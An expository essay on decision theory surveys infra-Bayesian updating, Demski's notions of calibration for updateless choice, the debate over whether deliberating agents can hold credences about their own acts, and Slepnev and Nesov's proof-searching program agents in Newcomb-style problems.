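In *Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence*, Appel and Kosoy start from a problem with ordinary Bayesian learning, which works best when one of the agent's hypotheses describes the world exactly. An agent can't have such a hypothesis if it is part of a world more complex than itself. But it may know that the world has some regularity, such as that every second bit it receives will be 0. Appel and Kosoy represent this knowledge by the set of all probability distributions that have the regularity.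 The agent then chooses the policy whose lowest expected utility across the set is highest. It doesn't need accurate probabilities for the remaining bits, but the regularity must be real, because that lowest expected utility is guaranteed only if the true distribution is in the set.

Updating these sets is harder than it looks. In an example from Appel and Kosoy, an agent sees a fair coin land and then says "heads" or "tails". It doesn't know which of two environments it is in, and has no probabilities for them:

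- In COPY, it gets 1 for saying what the coin shows and 0 otherwise.
- In REVERSE HEADS, it gets 0.5 after tails whatever it says. After heads, it gets 1 for saying "tails" and 0 for saying "heads".

| Policy | Expected utility in COPY | Expected utility in REVERSE HEADS | Worst case |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Say what the coin shows | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Always say "tails" | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.5 |
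| Always say "heads" | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Say the opposite of what it shows | 0 | 0.75 | 0 |

The best policy is to always say "tails". Now suppose the coin lands heads, and the agent updates each environment separately in the usual way. Saying "heads" gets 1 in COPY and 0 in REVERSE HEADS, while saying "tails" gets 0 in COPY and 1 in REVERSE HEADS. Both answers have a worst case of 0, so the agent no longer has a reason to follow the policy it preferred before the toss.

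To avoid this, it has to remember what it would have gained if the coin had landed tails. Since it would have said "tails", that branch contributed 0.5 × 1 = 0.5 in COPY and 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 in REVERSE HEADS.

| Answer after heads | COPY | REVERSE HEADS | Worst case |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| "Heads" | 0.5 + 0.5 = 1 | 0.25 + 0 = 0.25 | 0.25 |
| "Tails" | 0.5 + 0 = 0.5 | 0.25 + 0.5 = 0.75 | 0.5 |

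The agent now says "tails", as it had planned. In the general rule, a belief is a set of pairs (m, b). The *measure* m gives weights to outcomes, like a probability distribution except that the weights need not add up to 1. The number b is the expected utility from branches the agent is no longer in. The value of an act is the lowest value of b plus the weighted utility under m, across all the pairs. When an observation arrives, the agent

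1. removes from each m the outcomes that the observation rules out, leaving the other weights as they are;
2. adds to each b the utility that the removed outcomes would have contributed;
3. rescales all the pairs together.

Rescaling the measures together doesn't change which act is best, but rescaling each one separately would erase the differences in how strongly the hypotheses had predicted the observation.

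An ordinary Bayesian can ignore b because it has only one distribution, so b adds the same amount to every act. With several distributions, b can differ between them and so change which one is the worst case. Suppose REVERSE HEADS paid 1 after tails instead of 0.5. Then b would be 0.5 in both environments, and after heads both answers would have a worst case of 0.5. The agent would no longer have a reason to say "tails", even though the coin, the observation and the payoffs after heads are unchanged.

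An infra-Bayesian agent therefore can't update its beliefs without consulting its utility function and its plans for situations that did not arise. Two agents that start with the same set of distributions and see the same coin flip can end up with different beliefs because they have different utility functions. Dai had wondered whether the division between beliefs and values was an accident of human evolution, and infra-Bayesianism is a worked-out theory in which the two are not separate.

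Problems like Newcomb's need something extra, because the payoff depends on the agent's policy as well as its act. Appel and Kosoy include one environment for each prediction the predictor might make, and give the agent an infinite reward, called "Nirvana", if it ever acts contrary to that environment's prediction. If the agent takes one box, it gets $1,000,000 where this was predicted and an infinite reward where it wasn't, so its worst case is $1,000,000. If it takes both boxes, its worst case is $1,000, so it takes one box. Appel has said that the trick at first seemed like a "weird hack", but that it follows naturally from a more elegant version of the mathematics.

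Brittany Gelb's *Fundamentals of Infra-Bayesianism* covers agents that face such problems repeatedly. It claims that infra-Bayesian agents choose optimally in cases, including counterfactual mugging, where causal or evidential theorists go wrong, provided a condition called *pseudocausality* holds. Roughly, the condition is that what happens to an agent doesn't depend on what it would do in situations that have no chance of arising.

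### Can the agent be in the situation described?

Abram Demski defends updateless choice by asking what it means to put an agent into a decision problem. Many philosophers treat decision theory as the study of good advice. They describe someone's beliefs, desires and options at one moment, which Demski calls a *decision-point*, and ask what she should do. He prefers to think like a designer choosing which decision procedure to build. A *decision procedure* is a function from decision-points to actions, and a *decision problem* is a function from decision procedures to outcomes, possibly with randomness. The outcome may depend on what the procedure would do at several decision-points, including merely hypothetical ones, but not on the procedure's source code.

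On this definition, we can run a procedure through a problem and check whether the beliefs we gave the agent match what happens. Demski calls the problem *calibrated* for that procedure if they match. He thinks it is unfair to misinform an agent about its situation and then blame it for choosing badly.

His example of a problem that fails is the Smoking Lesion, in which smoking doesn't cause cancer, but a genetic lesion tends to cause both. The agent prefers smoking to not smoking, whether or not she has cancer. A causal decision theorist smokes, since smoking won't give her the lesion.

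Suppose half of all people have the lesion, and that everyone who has it gets cancer and nobody else does. Suppose also that 80% of people with the lesion smoke, compared with 20% of people without it. The agent therefore believes that 80% of smokers get cancer. But if we run a causal decision theorist through the problem many times, she smokes every time, with or without the lesion, so only 50% of her runs end in cancer. If she knows how she makes decisions, she can't believe that the statistics apply to her. They wouldn't apply to an agent who never smoked either, because 50% of her runs would end in cancer, while only 20% of nonsmokers in the population get it.

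Something similar seems to happen in Transparent Newcomb, where the agent can see into both boxes. The small box always contains $1,000. Omega puts $1,000,000 in the large box if it predicts that she would take only that box on seeing it full. She sees that the large box is full. Causal and evidential theorists take both boxes. Schwarz agrees that this is rational because it guarantees $1,000 more, even though almost everyone who takes one box gets $1,000,000 and most people who take both get $1,000. An updateless agent takes only the large box, because agents with that policy find it full.

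In Transparent Newcomb, if Omega predicts perfectly, an agent who would take both boxes never sees a full one, so she can't be in the situation described either. Yet Demski considers this problem legitimate and the Smoking Lesion defective, and he offers two definitions of calibration to explain the difference.

### Two definitions of calibration

Under *observation calibration*, every decision-point comes with an observation, and the agent acts on that observation alone, without memory of earlier ones. Her probabilities must equal the true probabilities given that observation. This requirement doesn't apply to observations that have no chance of occurring.

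Transparent Newcomb satisfies the definition for every procedure. An agent who would leave the small box sees a full large box, an agent who would take both sees an empty one, and each correctly believes what she sees. Omega also considers what the agent who takes both would do on seeing a full box, but she never sees one, so the definition sets no requirement for her beliefs in that case. The Smoking Lesion does not satisfy the definition, because the causal theorist has the wrong probabilities in a choice she actually faces.

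Demski's alternative, *subjective-state calibration*, counts every time the procedure runs in the problem, even hypothetically. The probabilities an agent assigns in a given belief state must match how often the events occur when she is in that state. Transparent Newcomb fails this condition for an agent who would take both boxes, because Omega's hypothetical makes her certain that the large box is full when it is really empty.

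We can repair the problem by having her believe only that she *seems* to see a full box, and that she may exist only in Omega's imagination. Suppose she thinks she is equally likely to be real or imaginary. If she is imaginary, leaving the small box causes Omega to fill the large one, an expected gain of $500,000 for her real counterpart. If she is real, leaving it loses $1,000, an expected loss of $500. Even a causal theorist will then leave the small box if she cares about her counterpart's money. But the right probability of being imaginary depends on disputed questions about how to count observers, and Omega could even change the problem by imagining her once more for no reason.

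Demski tentatively prefers observation calibration because it seems to cover more problems. A technique called superconditioning can treat almost any change of belief as ordinary conditionalisation in a larger space of possibilities, provided that nothing goes from zero probability to a positive one. He concludes that essentially every problem that passes the subjective-state test can be reinterpreted as one that passes the observation test, while the reverse seems not to hold. This conclusion may be too quick, because a decision problem typically involves several possible later credences. *Superconditioning* (2024) shows that representing a shift from one prior to a whole set of later credences requires a general form of the reflection principle, which says that the prior is a weighted average of the credences that might replace it. Demski says he could come to think that the two definitions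 cover the same problems.

If we accept observation calibration and judge procedures by their average performance, updateless agents do best. They leave the small box in Transparent Newcomb and pay in counterfactual mugging. But one of Demski's readers had the opposite reaction to his examples. He thought a lesion might produce only an urge to smoke, which a person could resist, so she can still choose because the statistics are imperfect. He thought that with a perfect predictor and a full box, taking both boxes shouldn't count as an option.

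Infra-Bayesian agents can also have trouble with this version of Transparent Newcomb. An agent that would leave the small box if the large one were full, and take both if it were empty, should get $1,000,000. But its worst-case reasoning has to allow for an environment whose predictor expects it to take both boxes whatever it sees. The large box is then empty, the agent takes both, and nothing it does contradicts the prediction, so the Nirvana trick doesn't exclude this environment. The problem isn't pseudocausal, because the payoff depends on how the agent would respond to a full box, which it never sees. If the predictor occasionally filled the box by mistake, the agent would sometimes contradict the prediction, and the trick would work again.

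### Agents who don't know themselves

The philosopher David Lewis had already rejected a requirement like calibration. He was responding to the *tickle defence*, according to which a self-aware agent can detect the lesion's influence as an urge to smoke. Once she accounts for the urge, her choice gives her no further evidence about the lesion. Lewis accepted that a fully rational agent would therefore never face this kind of problem, if rationality includes self-knowledge. But he thought decision theory should also apply to partly rational agents, such as someone who doesn't know her own motives but still has to decide whether to smoke.

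Demski replies that Lewis is thinking as an adviser. A designer doesn't build in a flaw on purpose, so she doesn't need a theory of how best to act with one. Demski also doubts that the lack of self-knowledge would last. An agent that can't inspect its own beliefs, preferences or decision procedure can still observe what it does. Over time it should learn how it behaves, and he thinks this is enough for the tickle defence.

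The reply doesn't help someone facing a choice for the first time, and Demski accepts that calibration is an idealisation. Agents can be badly mistaken about their circumstances, and Bayesian updating doesn't guarantee that they will become calibrated. He would give up the calibration requirement only for a theory of what agents can learn and when. Until he has one, he usually counts it in a procedure's favour if it can't be put into a problem, because it will never make that mistake.

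Others, such as the philosopher William MacAskill, see nothing to argue about, because a causal theorist can distinguish the right act from the right sort of person to be. It may be best to be someone who leaves the small box, and still best to take it when you can see that the large box is full. Demski objects that an animal's parts and habits serve common purposes, and he thinks good advice likewise shouldn't make a single agent's decisions work against one another.

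It is hard to say exactly when they do. Demski considers requiring that no other policy be better from at least one decision-point and worse from none. But refusing to pay Omega meets this condition, because paying makes the agent who has seen tails worse off. He also sketches a view on which an agent may be uncertain about what it values, and its decisions need to share only that uncertainty. An agent that cares only about the real world could then treat the result of Omega's toss as one of the facts that determine what it values, and refuse to pay. The agent would act as though it updated on everything if every fact counted in this way, and would be fully updateless if its values were already settled. Demski says he has not worked out the details, but on this view choosing whether to update is partly choosing what to care about.

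### Who supplies the prior?

Demski points out a gap in his own case for updateless choice. Each observation-calibrated problem has an optimal updateless procedure, but no single procedure is optimal for all of them. A decision-point contains the agent's current credences, not the ones she had before she observed anything. If she has seen the coin land tails, she can't work out how likely heads was from her present certainty, so someone has to build that probability into the procedure. Evidential theorists need only the agent's current beliefs, and causal theorists need those beliefs and knowledge of what causes what.

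If the coin is fair but the updateless agent's prior gives heads a probability below 1/101, the agent will refuse to pay and forgo an average of $4,950 a game. An agent that updates loses nothing by being wrong about heads once it has seen tails, because its decision no longer depends on how likely heads was. The updateless agent's decision depends on its probabilities even for branches that observation has ruled out, so it needs accurate beliefs about more things than the agent that updates.

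Demski thinks the drawback is small if we already think of an agent as having a prior, as Bayesians often do. It is larger if the agent's concepts change over time, because the old prior may not assign probabilities to the propositions the agent now considers. One possible solution is to include the prior in the agent's state alongside its current credences.

It is also unclear how much mathematics a prior should contain. Suppose Omega uses the 10,000th digit of pi instead of a coin, asks for $100 if the digit is odd, and would have paid $10,000 if it had been even. An agent will pay if its prior treats the digit as unknown, but will refuse if its designers included the digit in the prior, because the even case then has zero probability.

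## Can you hold probabilities about your own choice while you deliberate?

Isaac Levi and Wolfgang Spohn think no agent should have act credences, which are credences about which of her present options she will choose. Levi's slogan for this view is "deliberation crowds out prediction".

### Two versions of the thesis

Wlodek Rabinowicz, in *Does Practical Deliberation Crowd Out Self-Prediction?*, distinguishes two versions:

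- *Weak thesis*: an agent who is choosing does not give any of her options a probability of 0 or 1.
- *Strong thesis*: an agent who is choosing does not give any of her options a probability at all.

If the walker is 70% sure that she will take the umbrella, she violates the strong thesis but not the weak one. The weak thesis has many supporters, including Jeffrey. Some formal agent designs follow a similar rule, under which the agent can't prove, before it acts, what it will do. Levi and Spohn defend the strong thesis as well. Levi, and Spohn in his later work, apply it only to the present choice, so an agent may still predict what she will choose tomorrow.

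Levi (2007), in *Deliberation Does Crowd Out Prediction*, prefers to word the weak thesis as a requirement that the agent regard each option as a serious possibility. His wording allows an option to have a probability of 0, because events with that probability can still be possible. For example, if you toss a fair coin forever, the probability that the share of heads won't settle at one half is 0, but it is still possible.

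The strong thesis also rules out credences in anything that depends on the choice. Suppose the walker is certain to stay dry with the umbrella and has a 60% chance of getting wet without it. If she had a credence of 0.18 in getting wet, she could divide it by 0.6 to get her credence in leaving the umbrella, 0.3. Someone who accepts the strong thesis must therefore say that she has no credence in getting wet until she has decided. Elliott complained that Savage's theory was missing this same credence.

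### Bets on your own act

Spohn and Levi start from the idea that credences guide action, so an agent's credence should show in the bets she accepts. Her *betting rate* is the highest price she would pay for a bet, divided by the prize. If her credence in rain is 0.6, she will pay up to 1.8 for a bet on rain with a prize of 3, and up to 3.6 for one with a prize of 6, so her betting rate is 0.6 in both cases.

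Now suppose she is deciding between the cinema, which is worth 10 to her, and a concert, which is worth 12. Someone offers her a prize if she goes to the cinema.

| Prize for going to the cinema | Highest price she would pay | Betting rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 1 | 1/3 |
| 6 | 4 | 2/3 |
| 20 | 18 | 9/10 |

With a prize of 3, she can pay 1 and go to the cinema, which gives her 10 + 3 − 1 = 12, as much as the concert. With a prize of 6, she can pay 4 and still get 12. The bet works as a bonus for going to the cinema, so she only has to check whether the prize minus the price makes up for the 2 units by which she prefers the concert. Her betting rate rises with the prize and doesn't measure any belief about where she will go.

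Liu and Price (2019) show in *Ramsey and Joyce on Deliberation and Prediction* that Ramsey's method has the same limit, because it defines credences by choices between gambles. Ramsey wrote that the truth of "I will do it" is not "an intellectual problem" for someone deciding whether to do it.

Rabinowicz objects that the calculation assumes she is certain to go to the cinema if she buys the bet. If she thinks there is a 20% chance that she will buy it and go to the concert anyway, she should pay at most 3.2 for the prize of 6. She could rule out that chance if she were certain of her own rationality. But then she could also work out which option she will choose, and under the weak thesis she can't be certain of that.

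A revised argument avoids the assumption. Suppose an agent thinks she will probably go to the concert rather than the cinema. If someone then offers her a bet that costs 1 and pays 6 if she goes to the cinema, she expects to take the bet and go to the cinema, so the offer changes the credence it was supposed to measure.

However, the same argument would apply to future choices, since a bet today on going to the cinema next month also gives her a reason to go. Rabinowicz thinks it would be deeply worrying if nobody could predict their own future choices. He describes a game in which the first player can stop immediately, which gives both players 9, or continue. If she continues, the second player can either end the game with 0 each or let her choose between 0 each and 10 each. The first player has no reason to continue unless she predicts that she will later choose 10 each.

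We could measure her credence about her choice next month by offering a bet that she would forget as soon as she accepted it, so that it couldn't influence her. But if she has to choose now, she has no time to forget the bet. Rabinowicz therefore accepts that an agent has no betting rates for her present options, but he concludes that she can have credences without them.

Rabinowicz also describes an arrangement that could in principle reveal an agent's credences about her own choice. She agrees to the price and prize of a bet that pays out if she goes to the cinema, without knowing whether she will have to buy the bet or sell it. Going would benefit her as buyer and hurt her as seller, so if she has no idea which she will be, the agreement gives her no reason to go or stay away. Suppose her credence in going is 0.4 and the prize is 10. At a price of 4, buying and selling both have an expected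 value of 0. At any other price, one side has a negative expected value, and she will refuse the agreement if she judges it by its worse side. Rabinowicz admits that people are rarely this ignorant about which side of a bet they will get. She would also refuse even at 4 if she followed certain other rules for choosing under uncertainty, including one of Levi's.

### Levi's argument from feasible options

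Levi's own argument uses a bet on the better option. Suppose someone offers our agent a prize of 6 for going to the concert. She can pay as much as 6, go to the concert and get her 6 back, which leaves her with 12, more than the cinema is worth. Her betting rate is therefore 1. The argument then goes as follows:

1. If the agent's credences about her options equal her betting rates, she is certain that she will choose the best option.
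2. If she is certain that she won't choose an option, it isn't feasible, which means that it isn't available for her to choose.
3. So only the best option is feasible, and principles of rational choice never rule anything out.

Levi thinks principles of choice are pointless if they never rule anything out, so he concludes that an agent should not have credences about their own choice while deliberating.

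Rabinowicz grants the second premise for the sake of argument, though he calls it controversial. You may be certain that you won't do something only because you won't think about it, yet believe that you might do it if you thought about it seriously.

He rejects the first premise. The agent is willing to buy the bet *and* go to the concert, but it doesn't follow that she is willing to buy the bet considered on its own. A motorist behind a slow lorry may be willing to swerve and accelerate, but he won't accelerate unless he is sure he will also swerve. Likewise, if she has any doubt that she will go to the concert, she should not pay 6 for a chance of getting 6 back.

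Levi replies that the scenario rules out this doubt, because buying the bet and going to the concert is one of her options, and she believes that she will carry out whichever option she chooses. If she considers the bet on its own, she is no longer deliberating about the concert, and the thesis doesn't apply. This is a fair account of his scenario, but it makes the bet a poor test of belief. She pays 6 because she controls whether she wins, and someone with no opinion about what she would do could reason the same way.

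Levi's reply also makes clear that he doesn't think act credences are incoherent. An agent may have them as long as she doesn't use them to calculate the expected utility of her options, but without that use he considers them a "useless epiphenomenon" in deliberation.

### Are act credences idle?

Spohn argued that a decision maker chooses the act she likes most, however probable it is, so there is no point in saying that she has a probability for it. Joyce agrees that "I am likely to do this, so I should" is always bad reasoning. But probabilities that don't help to justify a choice might still have other uses.

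Rabinowicz begins by asking why an agent would lose a harmless credence. Yesterday the walker might have been 70% sure, on good evidence, that she would take her umbrella today. When she starts to deliberate, she still has the evidence and remembers what she concluded from it. He then suggests that the credence could save her effort, because she needn't spend much time on an option that looks unattractive and that she is unlikely to choose.

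His third example is the Death in Damascus puzzle. A man knows that Death is waiting for him in one of two towns and is good at predicting where people will go. Say that Death is 90% likely to be in whichever town the man chooses. If the man is 80% sure that he will stay in Damascus, his credence that Death is there is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74, so he has a reason to leave. But as he becomes more inclined to leave, Death becomes more likely to be in the other town, which gives him a reason to stay. The towns look equally dangerous only when he thinks he is equally likely to choose either. This instability is hard to describe without referring to his credence about what he will do. Spohn replies that decision theory is not a theory of the process of deliberation, and would be entirely inadequate as one.

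Joyce thinks we need act credences to explain how a person comes to act. In his model, the walker becomes more confident that she will decide to take the umbrella as taking it looks better to her, and she has decided once she is certain of this. She regards the act as under her control, so she is also certain that she will take the umbrella if she decides to.

Her confidence can rise in this way without any new evidence about her habits, which looks like wishful thinking. Joyce answers that her belief about what she will decide is self-fulfilling, so she gains evidence for it by adopting it. He therefore holds that a rational agent may ignore any evidence about what she is likely to do while she is deliberating. He calls this the *evidential autonomy thesis*, and like Levi he restricts it to the present choice.

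### Which theories need them?

Savage's theory doesn't need probabilities for your own acts, because it assigns probabilities only to states. Jeffrey's original theory does need them, because it ranks acts together with all other propositions and derives probabilities for everything it ranks.

A more cautious evidential theory could avoid credences about the agent's own acts. It needs the probability of each outcome given each act, but it can treat this conditional probability as basic instead of defining it as a ratio. Ramsey thought of conditional credences this way, Spohn suggested the change to evidential theory, and Jeffrey later accepted that credences could have gaps. The theorist would also have to weaken the axioms of preference, because a complete ranking of all propositions would bring back act credences.

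Probabilities about your own choice can also come back in other ways. Suppose that in Newcomb's problem, conditional on each choice she could make, the agent is 99% confident that the predictor expected it. Suppose also that, conditional on each prediction, she is 99% confident that she will choose as predicted. Together these assumptions imply that her credence in one-boxing is exactly 1/2, though they sound like the same claim.

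Levi points out that descriptions of Newcomb's problem typically give only the probability of each choice given the prediction. An evidential theorist needs the probability of each prediction given her choice, which she can calculate only if she knows how likely each prediction was. Suppose predictions of either kind are right 99% of the time, and she gives a 1% chance to the prediction of one-boxing. She must then think she has about a 2% chance of one-boxing, and learning that she was about to take one box would make her only 50% confident that it was full. Levi concludes that this isn't a proper decision problem. His objection doesn't apply if the description directly gives the probability of each prediction given each choice.

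Causal decision theory needs act credences in some problems but not in others. In Newcomb's problem, the probability x that the opaque box is full depends on how likely the agent thinks she is to take one box, but she doesn't need a value for x because taking both boxes is worth $1,000 more whatever x is. In Death in Damascus, the man's choice depends on which town is more dangerous, so he needs a probability for where Death is. If he has no credence about where he will go, he has none about where Death is, and a causal theorist can't calculate his expected utilities.

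Accounts that treat deliberation as a process, such as Joyce's, require the agent to have credences about her own acts from the start. Ellery Eells used such an account to defend evidential decision theory in Newcomb's problem. On his account, the agent becomes aware of her own inclination as she deliberates, so her choice gradually stops giving her evidence about what is in the box.

Rabinowicz thinks the thesis would do limited damage to game theory, because players usually need to believe only that the other players are rational. Robert Aumann's argument for a solution concept called correlated equilibrium may be harder to reconcile with the thesis, because it assumes that each player has a prior probability for every combination of actions, including her own.

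### Credences that disappear

In *Deliberation welcomes prediction*, Alan Hájek rejects the thesis. He rebuts arguments for it based on agency, vacuity, betting and decision theory, and suggests many theoretical roles for act credences. He also warns that if there are propositions to which one can't rationally assign credences, they cause trouble for the ratio definition of conditional probability, for conditionalisation and for decision theory. According to the thesis, there are such propositions every time someone deliberates.

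Liu and Price (2019), in *Heart of DARCness*, respond to several of his examples. In one, you are 50% confident before dinner that you will order red wine. Under the thesis, your credence disappears when you start deliberating at seven o'clock and returns once you have decided, though neither change comes from conditionalising on evidence. In another, you work out how likely an unidentified person is to choose each of their options, then discover that the person is you. It seems odd that your credences should suddenly vanish. Also, under the thesis, onlookers can have credences about your choice but you can't, even though you know more about your own wishes than they do.

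Liu and Price first answer that credences often lapse while people revise them. Suppose Miss Marple was 75% confident before lunch that the butler did it, but she found important new evidence at lunch and is still thinking it over. Saying she is still 75% confident would be misleading, but she hasn't reached a new figure yet. The comparison is imperfect because Marple has new evidence and the person choosing wine doesn't.

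Liu and Price's second answer relies on what the philosopher Richard Moran calls *transparency*. If someone asks whether you believe it is raining, you normally answer by considering whether it is raining, not by examining your own mind. In the same way, if someone asks what you are going to do now, you consider what would be best to do. You can also learn about your beliefs and actions from evidence, as you would for another person or for yourself last year. Liu and Price argue that deliberating rules out this second method.

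Liu and Price imagine a guest whose landlady asks him at breakfast whether he will have toast, and also whether he expects to order toast today. While he is deciding, he can hear the second question only as a repetition of the first, unless he starts treating himself as someone else whose behaviour he has to forecast. His phone might be able to forecast his order, but it isn't responsible for the decision, so Liu and Price don't count it as part of the agent. They accept that their thesis, that you can't hold probabilities about your own choice while you deliberate, is false of the guest and his phone together, and that it depends on what "agent" and "credence" mean.

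### Does Joyce really disagree?

Liu and Price argue that Joyce accepts the thesis but words it differently. Joyce thinks a partly formed intention involves a belief about what one will decide, and that this unusual belief makes itself true. Ramsey and Levi reserve the word "belief" for states that respond to evidence in the ordinary way, so they say that the agent forms the intention before she comes to believe that she will act. When Joyce says that a free agent must predict her own acts, he is describing how she forms intentions, and Levi never denied that she could form them. Levi denies only that she can predict her choice from prior evidence about herself, and Joyce says she may ignore that evidence.

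This is persuasive as an account of Joyce and Levi, but it leaves open the substantive question of whether an agent can weigh evidence about herself while she is still making up her mind. Joyce says only that she *may* ignore the evidence. Liu and Price think he should have made a stronger claim, because a deliberating agent is no longer weighing evidence about herself at all.

### Resolutions that will probably fail

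In *Deliberation and prediction*, Vavova thinks a deliberator could hold such probabilities, but that the evidence would play a different role. Her main example, from Berislav Marušić, is someone deciding whether to train for a marathon who has kept only 30% of her past exercise resolutions. If she treats this record as ordinary evidence, she seems to have three choices: believe against the evidence that she will succeed; make a resolution she doesn't expect to keep, which seems insincere; or stop resolving to do anything hard. Vavova thinks women considering a career in philosophy face the same problem when they look at the statistics. By one estimate, women hold only 16.6% of full-time jobs in the field.

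One runner has a place in a race but only a 30% chance of keeping up her training. Another is fit and sure to train, but has only a 30% chance of getting a place by lottery. A bookmaker should offer the same odds on both. But the first runner can decide to keep training, while the second can't decide to win the lottery. If the first runner treats giving up as something that might just happen to her, she is mistaken about what she controls, and she may bring about her own failure.

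The agent shouldn't ignore her record either. A smoker who forgets how hard it is to quit may try during a stressful month without support. On Vavova's view, the agent should take a low chance of success as a sign that the task is difficult and plan accordingly. The view therefore matters mainly for difficult acts and has little bearing on easy ones like ordering wine.

Vavova sketches two ways to represent this without leaving a gap in the runner's credences. The runner could be more than 30% confident that she will keep training, while accepting that the objective chance is 30%. This is hard to defend, because her earlier resolutions were also up to her, and she kept only 30% of those. Alternatively, she could treat her record as weaker evidence than lottery odds and be less sure that 30% is the right estimate. That is more plausible, but Vavova doesn't explain how it should affect the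 runner's decision.

### Predicting what you have good reason to do

In *Prediction and Decision*, Pamela Hieronymi's case against separate standpoints relies on people who are certain that they *will* do what they have good reason to do. She distinguishes prediction from decision by the questions they answer. When you predict that you will lose a match, you use evidence such as your opponent's skill to answer *whether you will* lose, whereas when you decide to lose, you use reasons in favour of losing to answer *whether to* lose. An answer to the first question can't replace an answer to the second. Suppose neuroscientists tell you that a chip they have put in your brain will make you decide to go for a walk at lunchtime. You may be sure that you will go, but you won't go intentionally until you decide to. The prediction can still be one of your reasons. For example, you might decide to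 leave now because you will be walking soon anyway and don't want to wait.

Levi and his allies could say that people are certain about such choices only because they have already made them. To answer this, Hieronymi describes a woman whose best friend is confident that the woman will adopt a child. The woman trusts her friend's judgement, so she is confident of it too. But she hasn't yet made this momentous decision, because she doesn't yet see the reasons the way her friend expects her to. As she comes to see them that way, she doesn't need to set the prediction aside. If anything, she becomes more confident that her friend knows her well.

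Another objection is that a person can't make a decision unless she regards the future as open. Hieronymi replies that the future must be open only in the sense that it depends on the person's decision. Someone with a genetic condition may have a 30% chance of developing a fatal illness whatever she does. Whether she falls ill is uncertain, but she can't decide it. The adoption is certain, yet it still depends on what the woman decides.

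If Hieronymi is right, Levi's second premise is false. The concertgoer could be certain that she won't go to the cinema and still have the option of going, and principles of choice would rule out that option because it is worse. Levi says that someone with only one feasible option has, in ordinary language, no choice. That doesn't describe the woman in Hieronymi's example well, since she won't adopt the child unless she chooses to.

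Hieronymi thinks self-prediction is not always harmless. Professor Procrastinate has good reasons to write the review, but his record suggests he won't. She considers this ordinary weakness of will, and thinks he should decline the invitation if he can't find a way to make himself write it.

Hieronymi also discusses Stephen White's character Pierre, who knows that he will eventually reveal a friend's secret. In one version, he tells it now to impress the popular crowd, since he is going to betray his friend anyway. In the other, he tells it now because letting it slip later would harm his friend more. Only the second Pierre's reasoning seems acceptable. Both make the same prediction about themselves, so she thinks the first Pierre's mistake is in his reasons for telling the secret.

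## How can a fixed program reason about what follows from its choice?

Levi thought deliberating agents should have no credences about what they will choose. Predicting one's own choice is a harder problem for a computer program, because its code already determines its choice. If the program can read that code, what could it mean to reason about what would happen if it chose something else?

*Embedded Agency* (2019) illustrates the general difficulty with two imaginary agents. Alexei can act on his universe and see what happens, but Emmy is part of hers, so her choice is one of the events in it. In 2010, Vladimir Slepnev and Vladimir Nesov worked out what choosing could mean for an agent like Emmy in very simple worlds. Their agent can treat its options as open because it acts before it can prove which one it will take.

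### An agent that searches for proofs

Slepnev (2010), in *What a reduction of “could” could look like*, models the agent and its world as two programs. The program agent() returns a number that stands for an action. The program world() calls agent() and returns a utility. Both are deterministic, and agent() can read the source code of both. Here is Newcomb's problem, where 1 means taking only the opaque box and 2 means taking both:

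```
world():
    small = 1,000
    large = 0 if agent() = 2, otherwise 1,000,000
    if agent() = 2, return large + small
    otherwise, return large
```

The first call to agent() is the predictor's forecast, and the second is the actual choice. They always match because a deterministic program returns the same number every time.

The agent can't find out what will happen by running world(), because world() would call agent(), which would run world() again, and so on forever. Slepnev's agent does the following instead:

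1. It searches all proofs up to a fixed length for statements of the form "if agent() = X, then world() = Y".
2. It picks the statement with the highest Y.
3. It returns the X in that statement.

The limit on proof length guarantees that the search will end. Slepnev suggested that the agent could return a random action or zero if it found no proofs.

In Newcomb's problem, the agent can find the proofs it needs just by following world() line by line under each supposition about its choice, without looking at its own code.

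| Line of world() | Suppose agent() = 1 | Suppose agent() = 2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Small box | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Large box | 1,000,000 | 0 |
| Result | 1,000,000 | 0 + 1,000 = 1,000 |

It therefore returns 1, and world() returns 1,000,000.

But the agent returns 1, so "agent() = 2" is as false as "2 + 2 = 5". In standard logic, an "if … then" statement is true whenever its first part is false, so "if agent() = 2, then world() = 5,000,000" is true. Why, then, doesn't the agent take both boxes to try to get 5,000,000?

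The agent doesn't, because it never proves that statement. Suppose it did, and 5,000,000 was the highest value it found. It would then return 2, making the first part of the statement true. But world() would return 1,000, so the agent would have proved something false, which can't happen if its axioms are true. In general, the agent acts on the proved statement with the highest utility, which makes the first part of that statement true, so it must get that utility.

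One reader asked why the agent couldn't go through this argument itself and conclude that it won't return 2. That conclusion would let it prove that returning 2 leads to 5,000,000, or to anything else. The agent can't do this because the argument assumes its axioms are consistent, and Gödel showed that a consistent system of this kind can't prove its own consistency. Someone outside the system who assumes the axioms are consistent can predict what the agent will do.

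### Control without a control variable

An engineer who wants to control a room's temperature usually starts with a formula that gives the temperature for each setting of the heater. The setting is the control variable. Slepnev's model has no control variable. Nesov (2010) points out in *Controlling Constant Programs* that world() takes no input, so its code completely determines its output. The calls to agent() can't be the variable either, because agent() also takes no input, and we could replace each call with its full code, leaving nothing in the program to vary.

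Several readers proposed a simpler agent that replaces every call to agent() with 1, runs world(), does the same with 2, and picks the number with the better result. Slepnev admitted that his proof search adds little to this when the calls are easy to find. Nesov's second version of Newcomb's problem shows when it does help:

```
world2():
    small = 1,000
    large = 0 if agent2() = 2, otherwise 1,000,000
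    if agent() = 2, return large + small
    otherwise, return large
```

The predictor is now a separate program, agent2(), which computes the same result as agent() but may have completely different code. If the simpler agent replaces only the call to agent(), the contents of the large box stay the same whichever number it tries. Returning 2 always adds 1,000, so the agent returns 2. The predictor also returns 2, so the agent gets only 1,000.

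An agent that searches for proofs does better if it can prove that agent2() = agent(). If agent() = 1, then agent2() = 1, the large box is full, and world2() returns 1,000,000. If agent() = 2, the large box is empty and world2() returns 1,000. So the agent returns 1.

Nesov's third version, world3(action), takes the agent's action as an explicit input and still uses agent2() to fill the large box. The problem is the same, but it is now even easier to make the mistake of thinking that the agent controls only the input. Nesov recommends plugging the agent's program into world3() and working out from scratch how the result depends on the decision. He thinks the problem statement shouldn't specify this dependence, because including some of it encourages us to overlook the rest.

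Causal decision theory normally takes as given how outcomes depend on the agent's choice. According to *Two Attempts to Formalize Counterpossible Reasoning in Deterministic Settings*, one can formalise the theory using Judea Pearl's calculus of interventions, but someone must first represent the environment as a causal graph. The paper discusses proof search as one of two ways to reason about logically impossible suppositions, such as "agent() = 2" when the agent returns 1.

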